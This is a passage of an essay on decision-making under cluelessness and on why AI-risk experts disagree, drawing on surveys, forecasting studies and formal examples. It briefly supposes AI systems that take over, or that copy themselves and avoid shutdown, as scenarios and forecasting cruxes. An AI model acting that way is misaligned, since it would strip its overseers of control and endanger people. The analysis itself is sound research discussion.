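To show how this affects a real choice, DiGiovanni models a research project meant to keep people in control of advanced AI. He divides the future into four outcomes: rogue AI takes permanent control and settles space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. To calculate the project's effect, he multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value, then adds the four results. He calls his inputs wild guesses. The table shows the calculation for one set of inputs, then repeats it with only the value of the benevolent-human outcome changed.

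| Future shaped by | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution if the benevolent future is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Something else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both versions the project works as its designers intended, making rogue AI two percentage points less likely. That is good overall only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42. He thinks people might reflect less than AI systems would before fixing their values for good, or might cooperate less, so such a future could be worth only 0.2, compared with 0.7 for one run by rogue AI.

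The arithmetic doesn't show that 0.2 is a reasonable value. Someone who can defend a figure above 1.42 and accepts the other inputs should conclude that the project helps. But those inputs are also in doubt. His range for the project's effect on the risk of rogue AI runs from a two-point cut to a one-point rise. The risk could rise because the research might speed up AI development or make companies complacent. A funder who cares only about people alive today can avoid valuing distant futures, but she still has to decide whether the project makes a takeover more or less likely.

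### Sandwiches and the far future

Michael Dickens, who had checked Neyman's model of the Bores donation, replied in 2026 that the argument would also rule out ordinary decisions. A person about to eat a sandwich hasn't thought of everything that could go wrong, and she can't show that she has overlooked only a little, because she doesn't know what she has overlooked. Dickens argued that if she can reasonably eat the sandwich anyway, an altruist can reasonably act on a best guess about the far future.

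DiGiovanni says that everyday choices and choices about the far future differ in degree. People understand everyday mechanisms well and have a long record of success with them, so any sensible way of filling in the missing details leads to the same answer. For an action's effects on all beings for all time, different ways of filling them in lead to opposite answers, and choosing among them is arbitrary. This explains how he can be clueless about the far future but not about everyday choices. It doesn't answer Dickens's question of how anyone measures what she has overlooked. DiGiovanni admits that nobody can do so formally, but thinks informal judgements are good enough. They therefore still disagree about how much people overlook, and it is unclear whether anyone can judge the overall effect of a project that would prevent deaths in the next ten years.

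Dickens also argued that forecasting gets harder gradually, from dice to wars to the distant future, with no point at which it becomes impossible. Nobody can list everything that might affect next year's wars, yet superforecasters predict such events better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts their record as weak evidence that intuitions about the far future are worth something. But he thinks these intuitions may be shaped by something other than the truth, such as which ideas happen to occur to people, and he sees no way to weigh that possibility against the evidence.

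A gradual decline in skill is compatible with both positions, since accuracy could fall to slightly better than chance or all the way to chance. No one can check which happens, because no one will ever score a forecast of an action's total consequences. Slight skill might not be enough under the strict rule anyway, for the same reason that one extra unit didn't settle the choice between the charities.

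### Whether unknown effects cancel

If the effects nobody has thought of were a case of simple cluelessness, people could ignore them. The philosopher William MacAskill takes this view of the effects of changing who is born, and Dickens extends it to unknown effects in general. Dickens imagines Alice asking him which of two hidden piles of objects is heavier. He would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but because he knows nothing about either, he expects no difference on average.

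DiGiovanni agrees that even odds are right when the evidence is symmetrical. One case raised in *AMA* is a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a counterpart equally biased towards the other. But he thinks evidence about the future is not symmetrical. If a funder discovers a new way for her project to backfire, she should also revise her beliefs about what else she has missed. The discovery might mean that many more harms remain undiscovered, or that she has now found the worst. If the unknown effects balanced exactly before the discovery, they would still balance afterwards only by coincidence.

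A commenter, Robi Rahman, answered that this was good news because people who learn how their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions and doesn't show which should outweigh the others.

He also offers a test case. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone who has no idea whether a pause would lower the risk hears that the number of signatures has risen to 40,000. If "no idea" meant exactly even odds, the extra signatures should make her favour a pause, which he finds implausible. Dickens doesn't find it implausible, because if the number had grown faster than he expected, he would have learned something, even if another hour's thought would move his estimate by more than the signatures did. So they disagree about whether having no idea differs from giving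 even odds, and the example convinces only people who already think it does.

### The defence of precise probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness threatens expected-value reasoning no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since people lack information in both cases and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that a person who is merely uncertain can say exactly which outcomes she is trading off, while a person who is unaware can't, and so has nothing to attach precise values to.

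Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that reasonable probabilities could vary enough to matter. In 2021 they wrote that no reasonable set of probability distributions would include any on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how easily such work could backfire. Their claim excludes every distribution on which the work does net harm, so readers who take the ways it could backfire seriously have no reason to accept the claim, while other readers will find DiGiovanni's range of probabilities too wide.

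Other critics say that imprecise probabilities lead to foolish choices. One commenter on DiGiovanni's summary cited the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Elga imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on the same event. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. The second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If her probabilities for the event run from 10% to 80%, the first bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. Under the strict rule she may refuse both bets, and so turn down a guaranteed $5.

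A defender can answer that she should judge whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every distribution, so planning to refuse both breaks the rule. If she has refused one, she should take the other. Her decision about the later bet then depends on what she did earlier, although nothing about the bet has changed. DiGiovanni accepts this drawback when he replies to a related argument about people who trade their way into a loss. He finds his own normative premise much more plausible than the principle that past choices shouldn't matter. Elga's bets therefore show a drawback of being imprecise, but they don't help anyone find the correct precise number for an AI law.

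Carl Shulman and the forecaster Gregory Lewis argue that people make better decisions when they commit to exact numbers. DiGiovanni replies that this argument is circular, because calling a decision procedure better on average already requires precise weights for the problems it will face. His reply is less convincing for problems where researchers can score the results and see which method did better. But those are mostly the near-term problems on which he thinks people have guidance anyway.

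Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, points out that people have to choose something in the end, whatever they think about probabilities, but having to choose doesn't give them a reason to prefer one option over another. Defenders of robust satisficing would let people choose by rules of thumb. DiGiovanni asks why a given rule should lead to better total consequences, and they would need some model of those consequences to answer.

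Some philosophers, including Yetter Chappell, conclude that one of the argument's premises about expected value is false, because they are more confident that some actions are better than others than they are in any of those premises. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, the way one might see that a cruel act is wrong. This dispute has reached a standoff, but he usefully points out that people who reject his conclusion should still work out which premise they reject. Someone who thinks it legitimate to ignore the effects she is clueless about should probably give to near-term causes. Someone who thinks people should always make a best guess about the total has to include every consideration, even very strange ones.

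### A competition to refute the argument

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* advertised a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), the contest drew 76 essays, but the judges didn't award that prize and said they had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who had all defended versions of cluelessness in print, so their verdict is not independent.

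Elliott Thornley's first-place essay uses the strict rule to argue against DiGiovanni's conclusion. Suppose plan A achieves 10 units if AI safety is easy and nothing if it is hard, plan B does the reverse, and plan C achieves 4 units in either case. If the chance that safety is hard could be anything from 0% to 100%, no plan beats another under every distribution. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 units whatever the chance is, so it beats C. The rule can therefore eliminate some options even when people are clueless about the others.

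Thornley suggests choosing an option that is the single best under at least one distribution. One judge, whose comments appear in *Results*, admired the argument but thought the recommendation too weak, because that option may look terrible under another distribution. For instance, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one view but disastrous on another that favours campaigning for a pause.

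Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under the strict rule a single dissenting distribution is enough to make two options incomparable. He would let preferences come in degrees, and one of his measures is

degree of preference = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

where each midpoint and half-width describes an option's range of expected values. For the two charities, the nets have a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45, while the wish has a midpoint of 6 and no width. The result is −0.47, a moderate preference for the wish. If the highest chance of running out of resources were 50% instead of 80%, the result would be +0.07, a slight preference for the nets. This bears out one judge's worry that the limits of people's probabilities are too vague for such a measure to guide them.

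### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Many people's first reaction to Mogensen's example is that a donor should compare the two children and ignore the rest. Kollin and colleagues turned this into a theory called *bracketing*, which rejects the normative premise. Under this theory, a person sets aside the effects she is clueless about and decides based on the others.

They describe two versions of bracketing. In *bottom-up bracketing*, the decision-maker considers each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom she can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better in total, and chooses the option that is better for those groups. In the charity example, both versions recommend the nets, because future generations drop out and the two children together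 get 10 units from the nets and 1 from the wish.

The versions can also disagree. Suppose an action gives Ann 1 unit more than the alternative would. For Bea and Cal, the effects depend on which of two equally mysterious scenarios is true:

| Scenario | Ann | Bea | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Two | +1 | −12 | +10 | −1 |

If the chance of each scenario could be anything from 20% to 80%, it is unclear whether the action is good for Bea and whether it is good for Cal. Bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and recommends the action for Ann's sake, although the action lowers the total in either scenario. Top-down bracketing rejects the action because its effect on the three together is clearly negative, and Kollin and colleagues prefer this version for that reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second place in the contest,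 defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On that view, Ann is the only person with a clear complaint, and the lower total can't override her interests because a total has no interests of its own.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with her original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues extend bracketing to sequences of choices in a way that rules out such losses. The rankings can still be circular, though, which remains a problem for anyone who thinks "better than" can't be circular.

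A more practical difficulty is deciding what to bracket. DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, thinks the way people sort effects into those they can weigh and those they can't may be arbitrary. A donor can easily set aside "future generations" if she treats them as one beneficiary. If she counts future people one by one, some may clearly gain from the nets, perhaps because they would not otherwise exist, and others may clearly lose. She can't bracket those people, so she again has to weigh huge numbers of gains and losses without knowing how they balance. For reasons like this, two of the judges doubted that anyone could use the best-justified versions of bracketing to decide what to do.

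If bracketing does work, Kollin and colleagues think it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. Projects justified mainly by the size of the future would lose that justification. A pandemic project might still be justified by its benefits to people alive today, as in Shulman and Thornley's model, provided that its effect on them is clear.

### Jesse Clifton's departure

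These arguments led Clifton to step down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For six years he had thought this was the most important work in the world. He wrote that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether interventions against s-risks reduce or increase total suffering. He also found it plausible that people are clueless about improving total welfare in general. He didn't think it made sense to lead the organisation while holding these views.

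The other members of the organisation's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a view similar to his, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over the leadership, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that work on s-risks faces a particular problem because the outcomes it aims to prevent are so unlikely. They still thought the work should continue, and planned to revise the organisation's strategy with these problems in mind.

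Clifton took a part-time post leading animal welfare grant-making at Polaris Ventures, a funder that had not adopted his view. He thought his moral views as a whole were more likely to support that work than what he had been doing, but that cluelessness might undermine the case for it too.

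## Why informed analysts disagree about priorities

Clifton and the colleagues who replaced him had worked in the same organisation and knew the same arguments, but they disagreed about whether its work was worth continuing. Such disagreements are common among people who study existential risk, and they often persist after long discussion. Sometimes new data would show that one side is wrong, but in other cases the two sides want different things and data would not resolve the disagreement.

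### Surveys of priorities

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. AI governance means the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The organisers thought people in the field lacked clarity about what to aim for. They asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. They also asked how large respondents thought the risk was, when they expected AI to transform society, and what overall plan they favoured. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. One of the team, replying to readers, regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT, which changed what governments were willing to consider.

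Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy surveyed researchers about technical research areas; of the 515 invited, 53 took part (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). The survey listed 105 areas and encouraged participants to rate only those they knew well, scoring statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement, on importance, was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Another, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. "Severe harm" meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, which is far below an existential catastrophe.

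The averages hide how much people disagreed. The table shows some of the areas with the most and the least agreement.

| Research area | People rating importance | Average importance (variance) | Average tractability (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 | 4.38 (0.38) | 4.25 (0.20) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 (0.50) | 4.22 (0.44) |
| Data-centre security | 7 | 4.14 (2.14) | 3.43 (2.29) |
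| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 (2.63) | 3.33 (2.97) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 | 3.43 (2.95) | 3.17 (2.17) |

Experts' ratings of the last three areas varied more than randomly chosen ratings would, since those would have an average variance of 2. One of these areas is feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability that tries to explain a network piece by piece. Gao defends it, while Nanda's team has largely left it. The average and variance of its seven importance ratings together imply that four or five people rated it 4 or 5, the other two or three rated it 1 or 2, and nobody rated it 3. The average of 3.43 therefore reflects a split between high and low ratings rather than widespread mild approval.

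O'Brien and colleagues found the most agreement about evaluating and monitoring AI systems, and the most disagreement about building mechanisms to make them safe. They warn that the sample is small. The top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, received its perfect importance score from three people.

The survey didn't ask whether research might do harm, so a rating of 1 could mean either that the work would achieve nothing or that it would make things worse. One respondent feared that the safety benefits of the top-ranked area might be offset by the dangerous capabilities it would help people develop. AI researchers also disagree about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

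Experts agree much more readily when they don't have to choose between interventions. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report overwhelming support among 51 experts for many safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. But two people who support every practice on a list can still disagree about which should get the next million dollars.

### Eight weeks of argument

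The Forecasting Research Institute's Persuasion Tournament had changed few minds about AI, so in April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller project to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

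Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted as a catastrophe either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion played little part in even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

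Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

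The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this partial agreement. The two groups can still disagree about what to do now, because someone who expects the danger in the 2400s has good reason to leave most of the work to later generations.

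Some of the disagreement depends on which question people are answering. Commenting on the researchers' summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt objected to its emphasis on extinction. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, though he otherwise largely agreed with the concerned group. People who disagree about the risk may still agree about policy. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance.

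### Scoring a crux

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their views, and preferred those that would be resolved by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. One score, the *value of information*, is the average amount by which learning the answer would change one person's belief. For example, a concerned participant who starts at 25% might fall to 6.2% if a certain event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. If she gives the event a 20% chance, the two figures average to her original 25%.

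The *value of discrimination* is how much learning the answer to a question would, on average, narrow the disagreement between two people. Suppose Clara and Sam are considering whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60% | 25% | 35% | 10% |
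| Sam | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in risk | | 24 points | 29.5 points | 9.5 points |

If we put the chance of such a finding at 35%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 16.5 points, so answering the question should remove 7.5 of the 24 points on average. The gap narrows only if testers find nothing. If they find the capability, both become more worried, but Clara's estimate rises more, so the gap grows.

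If Clara and Sam agreed on the chance of a finding, the question would usually have no value of discrimination. Each person's average estimate after learning the answer must equal their current estimate, so the average gap between them would stay at 24 points unless one answer left Sam more worried than Clara. A question can therefore be very informative to both without being expected to bring them closer.

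One of the best cruxes in the study, much like the one in the example, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. They suggest in their summary that no single question is likely to do much better, because people who could settle so large a disagreement with one question would already disagree less.

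The concerned participants' best questions were about AI alignment and alignment research, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems. Answering one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. The economic effects of AI, though widely discussed, were a weak crux for both groups.

### Single hazards and interacting systems

Analysts may disagree about priorities because they have different ideas of how a catastrophe would happen. Many study one hazard at a time, estimate how likely it is to kill everyone, and rank the hazards. Others think civilisation is more likely to fail from several disasters that make one another worse through trade, finance and food supply.

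Suppose a severe pandemic and a global crop failure each have an independent 5% chance of happening this century. Each has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation if it happens alone, but a 20% chance if they happen together. An analyst who studies them separately gets a total risk of about 0.01% and misses the 0.05% risk from the combination, which is about five-sixths of the total.

The choice of approach affects how people rank climate change. Toby Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next hundred years at about 0.1%, far below his figure for AI. Someone who worries about how hazards interact may rank climate change higher, because heat and failed harvests could leave countries less able to survive a war or a pandemic. They may also prefer food reserves and spare industrial capacity to measures against any one hazard.

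Data can reduce this disagreement. Researchers can measure how far the disruption spread when a ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, or when COVID-19 closed factories. They would still have to guess whether a much larger shock would spread in the same way. Argument can help too. The claim that everything is connected doesn't support any particular project, so an advocate of the systems view has to say which connections are most dangerous and how much a given measure would weaken them.

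### Starting assumptions and standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups began with different assumptions about unprecedented events. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as when humans helped drive large mammals extinct on most continents.

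New evidence closes such a gap slowly, even if both sides interpret it in the same way. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 1% and the concerned person to 77%, which widens the gap from about 25 percentage points to 76. The sceptic would need evidence favouring catastrophe by more than 300 to one to reach even 25%. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, but the decisive evidence for an existential risk might be the catastrophe itself.

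Argument may reduce the disagreement faster if it changes the starting points. For instance, the two sides could discuss whether the extinct mammals are a good comparison, given that people design and train AI systems but mammoths didn't design humans. They could also discuss whether it is still safe to assume slow change for a technology that might speed up its own development.

The groups also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The concerned participants were generally more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics said they would change their minds if real systems showed the dangers the theory predicted. By the sceptics' standard, the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 should count for more than another argument about what AI agents might do.

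Researchers could test part of this dispute by collecting old multi-step arguments about technology and checking how often their conclusions came true. The Institute also wants to study whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others.

But a track record wouldn't settle how much evidence to demand before acting, because that depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a precaution would completely prevent a catastrophe, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the harm done by the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. An official who thinks delaying AI would do a fiftieth as much harm as the catastrophe should delay it if the risk is above 2%. One who thinks it would do a thousandth as much harm should delay it if the risk is above 0.1%. The two could therefore agree that the risk is 1% and still decide differently.

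### Survival, quality and whose lives count

Some people want above all to prevent extinction, and others want to make the future better if humanity survives. In a simple model,

value of the future = chance of survival × average value if humanity survives

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and, if it survives, would achieve on average 30% of the value it could. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to the expected value of the future. Raising the average value by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Raising the average value is then the better aim unless gaining a point there is at least 2.7 times as hard as gaining a point of survival.

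David Manheim (2025) argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that increasing the value of the future is much harder than reducing the risk of extinction. He wrote that people know the most plausible causes of extinction and have some ways to reduce the risk, but nobody knows how to steer a complex civilisation over centuries, and most attempts might help in some futures and do harm in others. One commenter replied that supporters of reforms such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women improved the future by changing the laws of their own time. Another suggested that powerful AI systems with stable goals could set the direction of the future for a very long time. Manheim answered that giving AI systems such goals is the task of AI alignment, which most people would class as preventing extinction.

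This dispute is therefore partly about labels, partly about how much people can achieve, which historians could help to answer, and partly about values. Manheim noted that some people care about the next two or three centuries but much less about what comes later. For people who discount future welfare by 1% a year, a life 300 years from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today. Others can argue with them about what that implies, and they may change their minds, but nobody can show by measurement that their discount rate is wrong.

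People whose values differ can still compromise. Suppose one donor cares only about people alive today and another mainly about the distant future, and each has $1 million. Each could fund a favourite project worth 10 units by her own standards and nothing by the other's. But if both think, even for different reasons, that each $1 million spent on pandemic protection is worth 8 units, then by funding it together they achieve 16 units by each donor's standards instead of 10.

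### Who becomes an expert

People who think a danger is negligible seldom spend their careers on it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that everyone approached for an interview was at least partly convinced that AI was an existential risk. The interviewer also failed to get an interview with anyone from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, which many of the interviewees criticised.

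A field can look unanimous because people who doubt its premise don't join it. Suppose 1,000 scientists spend a week studying a supposed danger, and the 100 who decide it is serious join the field. A later survey of specialists would find that all of them take the danger seriously, even though 900 of the scientists who studied it didn't. But the specialists have studied it for longer and may have learned things that would have changed the other scientists' minds, so neither group's opinion is enough on its own.

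In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the choice of respondents probably affected the rankings too. They mainly recruited people who had written papers exemplifying the areas on the list, then asked them to rate the areas they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This may mean that good opportunities are common, or that researchers who see none have left the field. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

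Money can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues mention that an AI company may have a reason to understate what its models can do if the law would impose stricter duties on more capable ones. Five respondents who favoured measuring dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. Such researchers know more than most about what is holding them back, but they would also benefit from the funding. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

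More data could help. Researchers could ask people to rate areas outside their own as well as their own, and check whether the ranking changes. They could also interview people before and after they change jobs, or ask people who have left the field why they left.

### Ten opinions from one argument

Selection and interests make a group's opinions less representative, and members often learn from one another, which makes their opinions less independent. Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's study and helped to choose the study's concerned participants. O'Brien and colleagues report that it has also funded Redwood Research and the forecasting organisation Epoch AI. Someone who reads reports from four such organisations therefore shouldn't assume that they are four independent sources, though the shared funding isn't evidence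 that any of them reached the wrong answer, and the Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed with the concerned group.

Suppose ten equally reliable experts all rely on one argument, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9. By the earlier formula for overlapping opinions, they provide as much evidence as about 1.1 independent experts. Adding a thousand more would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

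A group can also waste what its members know when they speak in turn. Suppose a hundred people judge whether a project is good or bad. Each has some private evidence that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, and they announce their verdicts one after another. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so nobody learns what the rest knew. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If people follow their own evidence whenever the evidence available to them is evenly split, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the hundred had voted secretly, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

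To prevent a cascade, people can state what they would believe on their own evidence before they hear from anyone else, and keep that opinion separate from the one they act on after listening to others. TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, was reluctant to publish his own probabilities because he thought they would encourage people to defer to one another. He also wondered why the people he met had so many different reasons for expecting AGI soon. There might be many good reasons, but he had talked to a heavily selected group, and some of them might have adopted the conclusion before finding reasons for it.

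In the Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is sensible if the peers have examined the evidence themselves. But if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first, a group can keep an opinion long after the reasons for it have gone.

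### When to trust one's own view

The best argument for deferring is that most people can't check most questions. A funder can't master 105 areas of AI research, and her own hunch about data-centre security will probably be worse than a specialist's. In the Persuasion Tournament, the group's median beat a typical individual's forecast. Deferring to a group also protects against the unilateralist's curse.

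How far an analyst should defer to experts depends on how independent the experts are of one another. Suppose her own estimate is as reliable as any one of ten experts' estimates and rests on evidence that none of them has used. If the experts' errors are independent, she should give her estimate a weight of one-eleventh, or 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, her weight rises to 48%. With that same correlation, her weight is still 19% if her typical error is twice as large as an expert's. These weights don't apply if she formed her view by reading the same report as the experts, because her estimate then adds no new evidence.

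An analyst's own model is useful even when she defers to experts. It lets her ask them which assumption most affects their conclusions, and notice when an event has made their advice out of date. If everybody defers, nobody produces the independent estimates that make a group worth consulting.

TsviBT adds that funders can spend their money badly even if they all share a correct belief. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years and a 30% chance that it will take much longer. Some projects help only if it comes soon, and others only if it comes late. In each group, the first million dollars does 10 units of good if that group's scenario comes true, the second does 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. If ten funders with $1 million each all fund projects for the likelier scenario, the expected total is 38.5 units. If $7 million goes to projects for the early scenario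 and $3 million to projects for the late one, the total is 42.4. TsviBT himself forecast in 2023 that AGI would probably take decades, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Each funder needs to know what the others are funding as well as what they believe.
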